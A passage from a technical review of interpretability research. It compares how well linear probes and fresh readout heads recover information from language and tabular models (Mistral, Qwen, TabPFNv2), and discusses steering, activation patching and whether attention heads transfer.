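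For the relation task, Liang and colleagues also scored the models' own answers on 2,000 balanced pairs. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.028 to 0.344, against 0.683 to 0.725 for the probes on the same pairs. The lowest score belongs to Mistral-7B, which gave the answer "coincident" 99.8% of the time. If a model always names one of eight equally common classes, its F1 for that class is

$$\frac{2\cdot\frac18\cdot1}{\frac18+1}=\frac29$$

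and zero for the others, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.028. Mistral's score therefore reflects a fixed preference for one word. Correcting for such preferences raised the range to between 0.142 and 0.380, so they explain only part of the shortfall.

Labelled examples explain more of the probes' lead. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on 400 pairs using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network's existing weights. The scores for the models' own answers rose from at most 0.141 to between 0.637 and 0.699. Linear probes trained on the same 400 pairs scored 0.611 to 0.627, so they no longer had a lead. But LoRA can also change the representation, so this result doesn't prove that the original model already represented the answer and only failed to output it.

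In another study, a fresh readout improved accuracy much less than LoRA did. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Which Differences Matter?*, asked Qwen3.5-2B questions about arithmetic rules. A typical question might be whether $\min(x+y,\;y\times z)$ is positive. They trained an MLP readout on the frozen model to correct its scores for the answer options, and tested it on rules that behaved differently from those in training. The readout raised accuracy from 38.06% to 42.49%, while LoRA reached 57.08%.

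The frozen vectors may not contain the result of the arithmetic in a usable form, in which case no small head can succeed unless the network changes. The MLP may also have learned shortcuts specific to the training rules. As with TabPFNv2, the low score alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Readable, necessary and transferable

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Liang and colleagues tried to change three models' answers by adding the average difference between two classes to the models' internal vectors. At the largest strength, the answer switched to the intended relation in at most 7% of cases, no more reliably than with random directions. Answers about the status of a drawing never switched.

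Activation patching was more successful. Restoring the original vector of a corrupted drawing element often restored the probe's original prediction. But the experiment measured the probe's prediction, not the model's, so it shows only that the vector influences the probe.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates these properties for attention heads in three language models. One example concerns Qwen2.5-7B and questions that add or subtract clock times:

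1. **Necessary.** Disabling five selected attention heads lowers the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts the probability to roughly 15% of its former value. Other kinds of question suffer much less.
2. **Readable.** A simple probe on the outputs of the selected heads can identify the kind of task.
3. **Repairable.** After disabling the leading head of the five, restoring its normal output over the prompt repairs 82% of the damage.
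4. **Transferable.** Copying that head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question should make the model add. The log probability of the addition answer does rise, by 1.209.

In a control for the last result, the copied output comes from a question with the same operation as the target, and there is still a rise of 1.338. The apparent success therefore comes from copying general context between prompts, not the instruction to add. In Quirke's main table, all eight heads or groups of heads that pass the repair test fail the transfer test.

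The negative results are limited because the full test covers only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. A control with a known task vector raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open but had no effect when the prompt stated an opposing task, so the method may miss some states that could transfer.

The final label token of TabPFNv2 has all these properties because it is the only input to a native head with fixed weights. If the token from a query in one two-class table were copied into a query in another, the native head would return the first query's scores. A fresh head fitted to a single table tests only whether the label can be read from that table's training rows.

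### Targets and inputs compared with the tabular case

The studies differ from the experiment on TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 in what the fresh head has to predict and in how similar its training and test inputs are:

| Setting | Target of the fresh head | Training and test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 | True labels | Context rows that include their own label, then query rows that don't |
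| Rows in TRL-Bench | True values of removed columns | Alike, with the target missing from every row |
| Image vectors in RoFE | True labels | Alike |
| Federated classifier | True labels | Images that the network trained on, then new images |
| Questions about documents | True answers | Alike, after the same filter |
| Relations in drawings | True relations | Alike, from different drawings |
| Arithmetic rules | True answers | Same format, but new rules |

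None of these studies trained its fresh head on the model's own outputs. This matters most where the fresh head is more accurate than the native one. If one classifier is right on 64.7% of images and another on 43.1%, they must disagree on at least 21.6% of them. So as the fresh head on the federated classifier becomes more accurate, it becomes a worse copy of that classifier's decisions. A linear head trained on that classifier's answers instead should reproduce them easily, because the native head is also linear.

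Whether a fresh head beats the native output depends largely on how well training has fitted that output to the task. Averaging degraded the federated head, and the language models weren't trained specifically for the probing tasks, so a fresh head had room to improve on both. Pretraining fitted TabPFNv2's head to exactly the task the fresh head has to learn. A fresh head should therefore struggle to beat it, but that alone doesn't explain a loss of 25 points.

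Two of the other settings also include outputs trained for the task. In the federated classifier, the fresh head matched the native one when clients did not differ, and on all four document tasks the best probe stayed ahead after fine-tuning. In both settings, the inputs had the same form in training and testing. They did not for TabPFNv2's fresh head, which makes the mismatch between context and query rows a more likely cause of its failure, although TabICLv2's head succeeded despite the same mismatch.
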